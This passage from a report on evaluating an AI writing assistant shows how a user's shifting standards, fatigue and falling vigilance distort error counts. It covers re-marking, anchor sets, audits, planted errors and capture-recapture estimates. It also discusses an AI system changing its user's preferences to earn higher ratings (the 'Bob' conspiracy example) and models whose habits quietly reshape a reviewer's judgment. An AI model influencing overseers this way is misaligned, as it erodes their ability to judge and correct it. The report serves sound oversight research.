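In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by interviewing 19 writers while replaying their sessions and by analysing logs of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often appeared before writers had finished working out their own ideas. The writers then switched from thinking of points to judging the model's points, and built on the ones they accepted. Final essays were more likely to cover a topic if a suggestion had raised it, even after the researchers accounted for text the writer had accepted directly. Writers felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

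The assistants in these experiments were deliberately one-sided, and the experiments concerned opinions, not rules for judging drafts. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* examines simple judgments, which are closer to the analyst's case. People decided whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer 33% of the time when the AI disagreed and almost never when it agreed. The researchers report that working with the biased AI also increased people's own bias.

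No participant in these studies spent five months reading one model's memos. But the analyst reads the model's phrasing every day and gets no warning that "driven by" is becoming normal.

### Telling the causes apart

Each cause should leave a different pattern in the analyst's marks, though several causes can act at once. The patterns below are inferences, not established tests.

| Cause | Likely pattern | Useful check |
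|---|---|---|
| Learning | Verdicts change mostly on difficult memos, in both directions, and the new verdicts are stable | Ask the analyst to explain what the old verdict got wrong |
| Changed needs | One rule changes on a date the analyst can name | See whether the analyst also applies the new rule to colleagues' memos |
| Fatigue | Marks get looser and faster late in a session | Have the analyst mark the same memos again when rested |
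| Lowered expectations | The analyst lets more faults pass in the model's memos, across all the rules, but still endorses the rules | Mix in memos by colleagues and hide who wrote them |
| Influence from the model | The analyst comes to accept the model's own habits | Compare a phrase the model often uses with an equivalent one it never uses |

The last check is whether the analyst also accepts an equivalent phrase that the model never uses. Suppose the model often writes "driven by" but never "brought about by", though both make a causal claim. If the analyst now accepts both, they may have changed the rule on purpose. If they accept "driven by" but still reject "brought about by", they have probably got used to the model's wording.

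Lowered expectations are hard to tell from reduced attention, because an analyst who lets a fault pass may have noticed and accepted it or may have missed it. The analyst can usually find out which happened for a particular memo by rereading the sentence with the fault pointed out. The section on users who stop checking covers reduced attention.

### Separating the model's change from the standard's

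In month 6, the evaluator measures how far the standard has moved by having the analyst re-mark all 200 memos from month 1. The evaluator hides the old marks and shuffles these memos together with the 200 from month 6. The rule about dating sources makes it harder to hide which memos are old, because a citation such as "the January survey" shows when a memo was written. The evaluator can fix this by moving every date in the old memos forward by five months.

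Suppose the analyst now faults 40 of the month 1 memos (20%), where they originally faulted 60 (30%). They again fault 24 of the month 6 memos (12%). By today's standard, the error-reduction rate is:

(0.20 − 0.12) / 0.20 = 40%

The original figure was 60%. Of the 18-point fall in the error rate, 10 points (30% to 20%) came from the analyst's looser standard and 8 points (20% to 12%) from better memos. As before, this assumes nothing else changed, including the difficulty of the work.

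This split uses today's standard to judge the model. The month 1 standard could give a different one, because the calculation has a missing number:

| | Month 1 standard | Month 6 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 memos | 30% | 20% |
| Month 6 memos | ? | 12% |

Suppose the only change in the standard is that the analyst now accepts "driven by". In month 1, 20 memos had that phrase as their only fault, which explains the drop from 60 to 40. The missing number depends on how many of the month 6 memos that are sound by today's standard contain it:

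| Month 6 memos with "driven by" as their only fault | Faulty by the old standard | Points due to the model | Points due to the standard | Reduction by the old standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28 of 200 (14%) | 16 | 2 | 53% |
| 20 | 44 of 200 (22%) | 8 | 10 | 27% |
| 36 | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0 | 18 | 0% |

In the top row, the model had nearly stopped using the phrase by the time the analyst stopped minding it, so few uses became acceptable under the looser standard. In the bottom row, the model used the phrase more once the analyst stopped correcting it. It hasn't improved at all by the month 1 standard, despite a 40% reduction by today's standard.

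The analyst can't go back to marking memos as they did in month 1, but a colleague can apply the rules as the analyst wrote them then, using examples marked at the time. The evaluator should first have the colleague mark some month 1 memos that weren't among the examples. If the colleague's verdicts differ much from the analyst's original ones, the colleague's estimate for month 6 won't be reliable.

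### Noise in the re-marking

Some verdicts would change even if the standard hadn't. In the earlier two-week test, the analyst changed 15 of 100 verdicts, split almost evenly between the two directions. Among 200 memos that would be about 30 changes. The five-month results might look like this:

| | Faulty in month 6 | Sound in month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty in month 1 | 28 | 32 |
| Sound in month 1 | 12 | 128 |

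Of the 44 changes, 32 are in one direction and 12 in the other, a net change of 20 memos out of 200. The standard error of the net change is √(44 − 20²/200) = 6.5 memos, or 3.2 percentage points. The change in the user's standard therefore accounts for 10 points of the fall, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 16. The 40% reduction is even less certain. Its interval, calculated with the same formula as for the original 60%, is 4% to 62%.

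Re-marking only the 60 memos that failed in month 1 would give a misleading result, though it would save time. In the two-week test, eight of the 30 faulty memos (27%) passed the second time. At that rate, 16 of the 60 would pass even if the user's standard had not drifted, and the evaluator would miss the sound memos that now fail, which balance out those passes.

Slips can also distort the reduction itself. If the analyst misses the same share of faults in both sets, the two rates shrink in proportion and the reduction is still 40%. But suppose the analyst has an 8% chance of a slip in either direction on every memo. Then:

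observed rate = true rate × 0.92 + (1 − true rate) × 0.08

An observed fault rate of 20% corresponds to a true rate of 14.3%, and an observed 12% corresponds to 4.8%, so the real reduction is 67%. False alarms make the improvement look smaller because they add a similar number of faults to both sets. In this case, most of the 24 memos marked faulty in month 6 would actually be sound, and the analyst could find this out by rereading them.

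### When a stricter user hides progress

Drift can also make a model look worse than it is. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found this in 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that hadn't changed in that time. For the same pair, the share of voters who chose "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

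The same voters became harsher over time, so new users don't fully explain the change. People who joined later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. Chen and colleagues suggest that better models elsewhere raised people's expectations of all models. Harder questions could also explain the increase in harshness. The data didn't include the text of the prompts, so the researchers could only adjust for labels such as language, topic and difficulty, and the increase remained after they did.

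Across the whole site, an average model from August 2024 would be expected to beat an average model from May 2023 about 78% of the time. Over the same period, the share of "both are bad" votes went from 19.4% to 20.6%, so someone tracking only that share would have seen no progress.

In 2024 votes on which reply was better, the stronger model in each pair kept winning the same share of those that picked a winner. The analyst could therefore compare old and new memos side by side as a check, though a comparison can't show whether either memo passes.

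An improving model might make its user stricter. In *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, people who saw fewer clear symptoms began to count milder ones as illness, although the effect was small. An analyst who rarely sees an undated source may start to fault sources that give the year but not the month. Rarity can also have the opposite effect. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of people looking for cancerous cells, notes that people are usually less willing to report a target when targets are rare, and that feedback on each answer can affect which way they shift.

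Suppose the analyst had become stricter and, in month 6, faulted 80 of the month 1 memos (40%). The reduction by today's standard would be (40 − 12) / 40 = 70%, rather than the original 60%. The model would have improved by 28 percentage points, but the original marks would show only 18. With a weaker model, the original marks could hide the improvement completely. If the analyst faulted 60 memos in each month but would now fault 80 of the month 1 memos, the original marks would show no change, even though the reduction by today's standard would be 25%.

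### Which standard should count

The re-marking gives two answers, and the evaluator has to decide how to use them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies a similar choice for AI systems that learn to satisfy someone whose preferences change. It calls a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no way of acting is best by every standard the person could come to hold.

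In one example from the literature, a user named Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He scores the first one the system shows him −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one +100. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them has a positive total by the third theory, because the first one changed what he wants.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives such a system could have. Four of them correspond to choices an evaluator might make:

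| Objective | Whose standard scores the output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | The person's at the start | Holds people to views they have outgrown |
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Rewards the system for making people easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end | Ignores any objection the person had before the system changed them |
| Privileged | The one standard judged to be correct | Somebody has to choose it |

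The 40% reduction uses the analyst's final standard, since the analyst judges every memo as they would in month 6. This is why the model in the bottom row of the "driven by" table gets credit for improving. Using the month 1 standard avoids that, but if the analyst dropped a rule for good reason, the model would keep losing marks for following the analyst's wishes.

A considered standard seems like the natural compromise. The analyst could look at the memos whose verdicts changed, read the reasons for both verdicts and decide which they stand by, ideally after a few days away from the model's drafts. This should catch changes caused by fatigue or careless tolerance. It works less well against the model's influence, because the analyst has still read five months of its prose and may approve of a change that the prose caused, as Bob would if asked to reflect after his conversion.

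The choice is harder still if preferences are constructed. An analyst who worked out the standard by reading the model's drafts may have no earlier version, uninfluenced by those drafts, to return to. Shankar and colleagues question whether a "ground truth" set of verdicts exists for an evaluator to uncover.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious test. A system's influence is "unambiguously desirable" if every standard the person could hold rates the result at least as highly as having the system do nothing. As a goal for an AI system, this test can be so strict that it only allows doing nothing. It is easier to use in an evaluation, where the evaluator only has to decide what to claim. If the memos improved by both the month 1 and month 6 standards, as in the first two rows of the "driven by" table, the analyst can say so without deciding which standard is right. If they improved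 by only one, the report should say which.

When the analyst's earlier and current standards disagree, the cause of the change is a reasonable guide to which should count. If the analyst has learned something or their needs have changed, the current standard should usually count. If the analyst was tired, they should mark the memos again when rested. If the model's habits seem to have changed the standard, the evaluator should report the results under both standards and show the analyst some of the sentences they used to reject.

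### Keeping an anchor set

Re-marking 200 old memos every month would double the analyst's reading. A smaller anchor set can be used to check for changes in the user's standard. This is a fixed set of old outputs that the user re-marks at intervals.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, used a single anchor, a human-written research idea. They had 63 researchers rate it alongside six AI-generated ideas, then tuned the system to those ratings. Typically about three weeks later, the researchers rated the human-written idea again, along with six new ideas chosen by the tuned system. The new AI ideas seemed better, but the human-written idea's rating had also risen, by 0.44 points out of 10. Once Zhang and colleagues allowed for this, the apparent improvement disappeared.

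The rise in the anchor's rating could have been chance, since its 95% interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01. The experiment is better evidence that the gain was uncertain than that the researchers had become more generous. It also shows that one anchor isn't enough for one user, because an individual researcher's rating would have had to change by more than about 4.4 points to stand out from ordinary inconsistency.

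Here is a rough guide to the size the analyst needs:

standard error of the change in error rate ≈ √(share of verdicts that change by chance / number of anchors)

If 15% of verdicts change by chance, the margin of error is about ±11 percentage points with 50 anchors and ±8 with 100. An evaluator would probably detect a 10-point shift with 100 anchors but could easily miss it with 50.

The evaluator should pick the anchors at random from month 1. A second, smaller set of borderline memos is useful as an early warning, because drift will show up there first, but its error rate doesn't apply to ordinary memos. The evaluator should keep both sets out of the model's memory and training. If the analyst starts to recognise the anchors, the evaluator can use half in one check and half in the next.

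Anchors can correct a trend as well as reveal it. For each model, Chen and colleagues used pairs that didn't include it to estimate how much harsher voters became each month, then subtracted that estimate from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

### Dating and retiring rules

An anchor set shows that the standard has changed, but not which rule changed or why. To find that out, the analyst needs a dated record of the rules. Each entry should give the old wording, the new wording, the reason for the change and the memo that prompted it. An entry might include, for example, "From 12 April, 'driven by' is acceptable in headings, because readers know that headings simplify." The analyst should also record which version of the rules was in force for each verdict.

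Requiring users to write down a reason when they change their standard may slow drift that happens for no good reason. An analyst who has to explain why the phrase "driven by" is now acceptable may decide that it isn't.

When the analyst drops a rule, the evaluator should mark it as retired but keep the text, since a colleague will need it to score memos by the old standard. The evaluator should also remove the rule from the model's memory, along with any notes the model has derived from it. Otherwise the model will go on following the rule, and the analyst may start to mark the results as errors.

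Retiring a rule lowers the error count overnight, so the evaluator should score the month of the change by both sets of rules. Government statisticians do something similar when they change the basket of goods in a price index. Suppose the analyst drops a rule in month 3:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 30% | |
| Month 3 | 24% | 16% |
| Month 6 | | 12% |

Under the old rules, the error rate in month 3 was 0.8 times the rate in month 1. Under the new rules, the rate in month 6 was 0.75 times the rate in month 3. Multiplying the two gives 0.6, a reduction of 40%. The drop from 24% to 16% in month 3 doesn't count, because both figures describe the same memos.

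## When the user stops checking

An error count can fall because the user finds fewer of the errors, even if the user's standard hasn't loosened. The detection rate is the share of real errors that the user notices and reports. Here only that rate changes, while the rules and the difficulty of the work stay fixed.

### Reported errors and real errors

Ignoring false alarms, the relationship is:

reported errors = real errors × detection rate

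Suppose the analyst caught 90% of faulty memos in month 1 and 36% in month 6. The real totals are then:

- Month 1: 60 / 0.90 ≈ 67 faulty memos
- Month 6: 24 / 0.36 ≈ 67 faulty memos

The model produced as many faulty memos in month 6 as in month 1, and the whole 60% reduction is an illusion. Other detection rates in month 6 give other answers:

| Detection rate in month 6 (90% in month 1) | Real faulty memos in month 6 | Real change since month 1 |
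|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27 | 60% fewer |
| 72% | 33 | 50% fewer |
| 54% | 44 | 33% fewer |
| 36% | 67 | No change |
| 27% | 89 | 33% more |

As in the re-marking example, missing the same share of faults in both months does no harm to the error-reduction rate. Only a change in detection matters:

real reduction = 1 − (1 − reported reduction) × (old detection rate / new detection rate)

If the analyst also wrongly marks 3% of sound memos as faulty, the estimate from 24 reports at a 36% detection rate falls from 67 faulty memos to about 55. Rereading the 24 marked memos would catch most false alarms, but missed errors could be in any of the other 176.

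### How the loop works

An analyst who finds fewer faults has reason to trust the model more. They then read its output less closely, so they find even fewer faults. Either a real improvement or a lucky month could start this loop, which can then continue without any further change in the model.

Suppose the model produces 67 faulty memos a month. The analyst catches 90% of them in the first month, and that rate falls by a sixth each month. The analyst therefore reports 60 faulty memos, then 50, 42, 35, 29 and 24. On a chart, it looks as if the model is steadily learning.

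The loop does more damage if the provider trains the model on the analyst's reactions and treats silence as approval, much as the edit-cost methods described earlier give an unedited draft a cost of zero. In month 1 the analyst passed 140 memos, of which about 7 (5%) were faulty. In month 6 they passed 176, of which about 43 (24%) were faulty. If a model were trained to imitate the memos passed in month 6, almost one in four of its training examples would break the rules.

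Training on rewards has the same weakness. If every memo without a complaint gets one point, a sound memo always gets the point. A faulty memo gets it 10% of the time in month 1 and 64% in month 6, so the average penalty for a fault falls from 0.9 points to 0.36.

### Errors that nobody mentions

People often say nothing when a chatbot fails them. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used language models to label 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. The models found a failure in 62,557 of them. In 79% of those, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. In another 12%, the failure was plainly visible from what the user wrote, and the remaining 9% were mixed. A developer who counted only the plainly visible failures would therefore miss most of them.

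Silence doesn't prove that the user missed the problem. The most common pattern was an abrupt end to the conversation, and some of those users may have left because they saw the failure. In 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, so they had no later message in which to complain. Among longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. Unnoticed faults and noticed but unreported ones have the same effect on an error count, but they need different remedies, because an easier way to report errors helps only users who have noticed them.

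Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the old prompts to newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this means little because these were single prompts with no user to react to the new answers.

Skilled users report many more failures than less skilled users. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), Potts and Sudhof had a language model rate users' skill with AI in about 21,000 conversations. Failures appeared in 64% of the most skilled users' conversations and 24% of the least skilled users', and skilled users also brought harder tasks. Among the most skilled users, 59% of failures were visible, compared with 12% among the least skilled. That makes about 38 visible failures per 100 conversations for the most skilled users and 3 for the least skilled. Someone counting complaints would conclude that the model failed the most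 skilled users 13 times as often, when the labelled failure rate was under three times as high.

Part of this pattern follows from the method, because the skill rating took account of whether people refined the model's answers or passively accepted them. Users who objected to failures were therefore more likely to count as skilled. The pattern is still a useful warning that users can get better at detecting faults as well as worse. An analyst who gets better will report more faults, and the model will seem to get worse.

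### Automation complacency

Long before chatbots, researchers in aviation and other fields studied automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of mistake it produces. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when the model suggests changing "preceded" to "caused" and the analyst agrees. An error of omission is missing a problem that the system didn't flag. For example, if the model adds a note that it has checked all sources, the analyst may not check them and so miss one that has no date.

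According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. People are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to keep in mind. The analyst's detection rate could therefore drop in a busy month even if their trust in the model hasn't changed.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. If the analyst's provider replaced a one-click "faulty" button with a form, the reported error rate could fall even if the model made just as many errors.

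Changes to what the user sees can have a similar effect. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people verify AI answers about a document. People relied on the AI more when they had explanations written by a language model than when they had only the document, and they were worse at detecting the AI's errors. Showing them relevant passages from the document made them rely on the AI less. Neither aid lowered people's overall accuracy, probably because those who trust the AI more also accept more of its correct answers. An evaluator who measured only overall accuracy would have missed the drop in error detection.

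The most direct measurement comes from a test with planted errors. Claude Code can ask the user to approve each command before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

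If the analyst's attention fell that steeply, from 17% to 5%, an unchanged model would seem to make 71% fewer errors by the end of a session. But the testers worked in a practice environment where a bad command couldn't harm them, and Anthropic published the figures to support replacing these approvals with an automatic check. People who reached 50 requests may also have been faster and less careful from the start. The analyst has more reason to care about a memo that goes out under their own name, so their attention may not fall as much.

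### Does trust reduce checking?

The loop depends on trust leading to less checking, and the evidence for that step is weaker. Much of it is self-reported, and the reports conflict. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees trusted AI output without checking it. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people, mostly students who used chatbots often, and 67% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it.

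Pyae found no detectable link between trusting a chatbot and checking its answers (correlation 0.01, 95% interval −0.15 to 0.17). This counts against a strong version of the loop, but the result is fragile. When Pyae removed five people who had given the same answer to every question, the correlation became −0.12, which is in the expected direction but weak and still not statistically significant. The survey had only one question on each topic. It also asked each person only once, so it compares people with different levels of trust, while the loop is about one person whose trust grows.

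In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed a group of students and staff at a German university campus three times in about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. The share using AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. Participants also attempted four mathematical problems and said whether they thought the answers were right and whether they could prove it. On the hardest problem, 48% of answers were correct, and confidence exceeded accuracy by about 35 percentage points. Participants' confidence that they could prove an answer was about 14 points lower than their confidence that it was right.

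The reported decline in confidence in verification is uncertain because people joined and left between the surveys, the samples were tiny, and the researchers ran no statistical tests. They measured whether people felt able to verify an answer, not how often they tried. The share who used AI to check correctness rose from 52% to 70%, so some may have been checking more, though with the same kind of tool that produced the answers. The study shows that people may rely on answers they doubt they could verify, but it can't show that they checked less over time.

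A required approval step may not help if people can approve without checking. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) presents CoSLR, a system that helps researchers review scientific literature and stops at three points for human approval. After using it for about 15 minutes, 63 people rated how much they would trust its summaries without further checking. The average was 3.02 out of 5, the lowest of the positively worded questions, but 35% gave a 4 or 5. People who expected the system to save them more time tended to trust unchecked summaries more (a correlation of 0.30). The study recorded attitudes after a single session, so it doesn't show whether anyone approved a summary without reading it.

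Behaviour logs are better evidence than surveys, and they don't show a simple decline in checking. In the SWE-chat logs that Baumann and colleagues collected, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the saved code rose from under 20% to over 50% in eight months. Yet users interrupted the agent at a stable rate over that period, and they objected to its work about equally often whether it wrote all the code or only part of it.

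That average could still hide a decline among individual users. The number of code projects in the collection more than tripled between April and September, and newcomers may have offset older users who had stopped objecting. The logs also omit sessions that users abandoned. The safest conclusion is that the detection rate may be falling and that this needs measuring.

### When less checking is sensible

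Reading takes time, so an analyst whose model has improved may be right to read less. Suppose a careful reading takes three minutes and catches 90% of faulty memos, and each fault that gets through costs 20 minutes later. The time saved by reading one memo is:

fault rate × 0.9 × 20 minutes

At a fault rate of 30%, reading a memo saves 5.4 minutes and takes three, so it is worthwhile. At 12% it saves only 2.2 minutes, so the analyst should stop reading every memo. But the analyst needs the real fault rate to make this decision. If the 12% comes from the analyst's own reports and the real rate is still 33%, reading would save six minutes a memo, and it would be a mistake to skip it.

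Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports internal figures that fit the benign explanation. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times they intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This drop is consistent with sensible trust, provided that the measure of success didn't depend on staff noticing the failures.

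People may also change how they check. The same study found that newer users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. But the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that new users approve each step, while experienced users watch and step in when something goes wrong. Whether oversight appears to fall or rise with experience therefore depends on whether an evaluator counts refused approvals or interruptions.

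Neither count measures the share of errors that users caught. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study also compared different people rather than following the same people over time.

The analyst could similarly switch from reading every memo in full to searching for causal words and running a script that lists undated sources. They would spend less time reading but might catch more faults.

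An external check can help show whether users accept more output because it is better or because they scrutinise it less. In SWE-chat, users kept 65% of the agent's code when it wrote nearly everything and 56% when they shared the work. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher figure could mean better code or less careful users. They also ran a security scanner, which found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in the first case and 0.15 in the second. Users kept more of the code even though it had more security problems, which suggests less scrutiny. But the two groups may have been building different things, and a security scanner detects only one kind of fault.

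For the analyst, three measurements together would distinguish the explanations:

| What happened | Time spent reading | Real faults in a careful audit | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model improved and the analyst sensibly reads less | Falls | Fall | May fall |
| The analyst found a better way to check | Falls | Need not change | Stay high or rise |
| The analyst stopped checking and the model is the same | Falls | Stay the same | Fall |

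Even when a user is right to read less, doing so can make the error count unreliable. In the top row, the analyst loses nothing by skimming, but the evaluator can no longer use the analyst's reports to measure the model.

### Log what the user opened

The easiest remedy is to record which memos the analyst opened and for how long. Suppose the log for month 6 shows that the analyst never opened 40 of the 200 memos, opened 60 for less than 15 seconds, and kept the other 100 open for longer. A 300-word memo takes more than a minute to read at an ordinary speed, so the analyst can't have properly read more than 100. If all 24 reports come from those 100, the fault rate among memos the analyst may have read is 24%, twice the 12% rate across all 200.

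The evaluator shouldn't apply that 24% to the other 100 memos, because the analyst may have chosen to read the ones that looked risky, in which case the rest are probably better. The evaluator should record the unread memos as unchecked, and the provider should leave them out of any training data instead of treating them as approved.

Different kinds of review need separate logs. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users refuse only 3% of its requests to run a command but reject 39% of its plans. A single combined rate would hide how rarely users refuse commands. A log of how users review finished work can also miss whether they checked the earlier steps. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) points out that AI agents typically work from start to finish and users inspect only the result. The analyst's log might show two minutes spent on a memo but not whether anyone looked at the calculation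 behind its figures.

The log can show that the analyst didn't check, but not that they did, because an open window doesn't prove attention. The analyst's own confidence can't establish it either. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 researchers' accounts of how they had judged AI-written code. Just over half mentioned running the code, 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned a review by another person. The researchers' confidence in their evaluation had no reliable connection with the methods they described.

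### Audit a random sample

A careful audit measures the errors that routine checking missed. The evaluator takes a random sample of the memos the analyst passed, including any the analyst never opened, and the analyst reads each one slowly with the rules at hand. Mixing in a few memos the analyst had marked as faulty, and hiding all the earlier verdicts, helps keep the analyst from expecting every memo to be sound.

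Suppose the analyst audits 50 of the 176 memos they passed in month 6 and finds 12 faulty (24%). Then:

missed faulty memos ≈ 0.24 × 176 ≈ 42

Including the 24 that the analyst had already reported, there were about 66 faulty memos, so the routine detection rate was 24/66, or 36%. The 95% interval for the share of passed memos that are faulty is about 14% to 37%, which puts the total number of faulty memos between 49 and 90.

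An audit also works on old memos, as long as the analyst still applies the same standard. Suppose an audit of 50 of the 140 memos passed in month 1 finds 2 faulty ones. That implies the analyst missed about 6 faulty memos that month, which brings the total to 66. The best estimate is now that the model hasn't improved. The interval is wide, from roughly a 27% reduction to a 40% increase, but reading 100 extra memos was enough to rule out the 60% reduction that the analyst originally reported.

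If the analyst still misses a fifth of the faults when reading carefully for an audit, the real total is higher than the estimate. *Trusting the Tool* notes that asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. To make the reading more careful, the analyst could record a verdict on each of the three rules before seeing any note from the model about its own checks.

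### Plant errors

An evaluator who plants errors already knows where they are, so the test doesn't need a perfect reader. Hümmer and colleagues suggest a similar test for future research, in which people try to find the mistakes in deliberately wrong AI solutions.

To plant an error, a colleague takes a memo that is sound by the analyst's rules and adds one mistake of a kind the model makes. They might delete the survey's date or change "preceded" to "caused". The altered memo arrives among the ordinary ones at a random point in the month, and the colleague records whether the analyst marks that mistake, ignoring complaints about anything else in the memo.

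Suppose the analyst catches 9 of 25 planted errors. The estimated detection rate is 36%, but with so few plants the 95% interval runs from about 20% to 55%. Dividing the 24 reports by each end of that interval gives:

- 24 / 0.555 ≈ 43 faulty memos
- 24 / 0.202 ≈ 119 faulty memos

So the real number of faulty memos in month 6 could be from 43 to 119. If the total for month 1 was 67, the model could have improved by about a third or become much worse. With 100 plants and 36 caught, the range would narrow to about 52 to 88. That many plants in one month would make up a large part of the analyst's work, so the evaluator would have to spread them over several months and assume that the analyst's detection rate stayed the same.

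The mix of plants matters as well as the number. Suppose the analyst caught 7 of 9 missing dates, 1 of 8 missing ranges and 1 of 8 causal claims. That is still 9 of 25. If the 24 real reports consist of 14 memos with missing dates, 5 with missing ranges and 5 with causal claims, and each memo has one fault, the estimate by rule is:

14 / (7/9) + 5 / (1/8) + 5 / (1/8) = 18 + 40 + 40 = 98

The overall rate gave 67. The rates for ranges and causal claims each rest on a single catch, so 98 is a very rough figure, but it shows how an average over easy and hard faults can mislead. The planted faults should at least be of the same kinds as the real ones, and an audit can show what the missed faults look like.

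Even then, planted errors may be easier to see than real ones. A colleague who swaps in "caused" may leave a sentence that no longer fits its paragraph, while the model builds the whole paragraph around its causal claim. If the analyst catches 36% of planted errors but only 24% of real ones, the 24 reports imply 100 faulty memos, not 67. The evaluator can test for this by showing another colleague a mix of planted and real errors and asking which are which. If the colleague can tell, the evaluator needs to make the planted errors more like the real ones.

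A planted error must never reach the memo's readers. The simplest safeguard is to hold each altered memo until the analyst has judged it, then reveal the error and restore the original before anyone can send it. The provider must also keep altered memos out of the model's memory and training. Otherwise the model would learn that errors the analyst missed are acceptable, and it would be corrected for caught errors that it didn't make.

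The analyst should know in advance that some memos will contain planted errors, because discovering a secret test at work would damage trust. But an analyst who expects planted errors may check more carefully, which improves the memos and inflates the detection rate. Anthropic's testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Similarly, the analyst could agree to a few planted errors every month without knowing when they will come. These would be less of a novelty than a sudden test, and if they keep the analyst alert all year, the measured rate will at least describe how the analyst now works.

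### Compare two independent reviews

The last method needs no planted faults. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of animals in an area: they catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch already have marks. Here a colleague checks the same 200 memos against the analyst's written rules without seeing the analyst's verdicts. Suppose the results for month 6 are:

| | Colleague marked faulty | Colleague passed |
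|---|---|---|
| Analyst marked faulty | 10 | 14 |
| Analyst passed | 18 | Unknown number of missed faults |

The colleague found 28 faulty memos, and the analyst had caught 10 of those (36%). If the analyst caught the same share of all faulty memos, the total is:

24 × 28 / 10 ≈ 67

Together the two reviewers found 42 different faulty memos (10 + 14 + 18) out of an estimated 67, so about 25 escaped both. This capture-recapture estimate is no more precise than planting. With only 28 memos to test the analyst against, the 95% interval for the total number of faulty memos is about 44 to 116.

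The calculation assumes that a fault the colleague finds is no easier for the analyst to find than any other. In practice both people will catch more of the obvious faults than the subtle ones, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose 20 of the 67 faulty memos are obvious and 47 are subtle. The analyst catches 16 obvious and 8 subtle ones, and the colleague catches 18 obvious and 10 subtle ones. Their totals are 24 and 28 as before, but the expected overlap is now about 16 memos, and the estimate drops to 24 × 28 / 16 = 42. The evaluator can reduce this problem by making a separate estimate for each rule, if there are enough reports.

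The colleague's mistakes raise the estimate instead. If 8 of the colleague's 28 marks come from misreading the analyst's rules, the corrected estimate is 24 × 20 / 10 = 48. The analyst should therefore check which of the 18 memos marked only by the colleague are faulty before anyone calculates the total.

An analyst without a willing colleague could mark the same memos twice. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier re-marking example, but one person's two readings are far from independent. If the analyst never notices a missing range in a table, they will miss it both times, and the estimate will not include it.

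## Using language models as stand-in judges and users

Audits, planted errors and second reviews need a careful reader, and the analyst's time is limited. The blinded trial and the consistency tests together take about 500 drafts, and a developer who keeps changing the model needs new verdicts after each change. Many evaluators therefore use a language model for some of the reading, usually to reduce costs. An LLM judge scores outputs in place of a person. A simulated user is a language model that receives a person's profile and imitates that person by asking questions, correcting replies or choosing between drafts. *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026), a study of personalised fact-checking explanations, used simulated readers to avoid collecting human preferences at scale.

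An LLM judge may have to apply rules the analyst has written down, or guess from a profile what the analyst would want. Guessing is harder, and most doubts about LLM judges concern it.

### From a profile to a score

Fu, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *PREF*, split the judging into three steps. Suppose the analyst has asked for a memo on why sales fell in March:

1. A language model lists what any good answer to the request needs, such as accuracy and completeness, and ignores who is asking.
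2. The model reads the user's profile, reorders the list and adds anything missing. For the analyst, it might put causal wording first and add dated sources.
3. The model scores the memo against the personalised list. A good fit to the user must not excuse a factual error.

The PrefEval benchmark pairs questions with user preferences. In one example, a user who dislikes fish asks for a Japanese dish. In a test on 200 of these questions, each with four possible answers, PREF gave the top score to the only answer that suited the user 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the model. But the preference was already written down, so the task was close to checking a single explicit rule.

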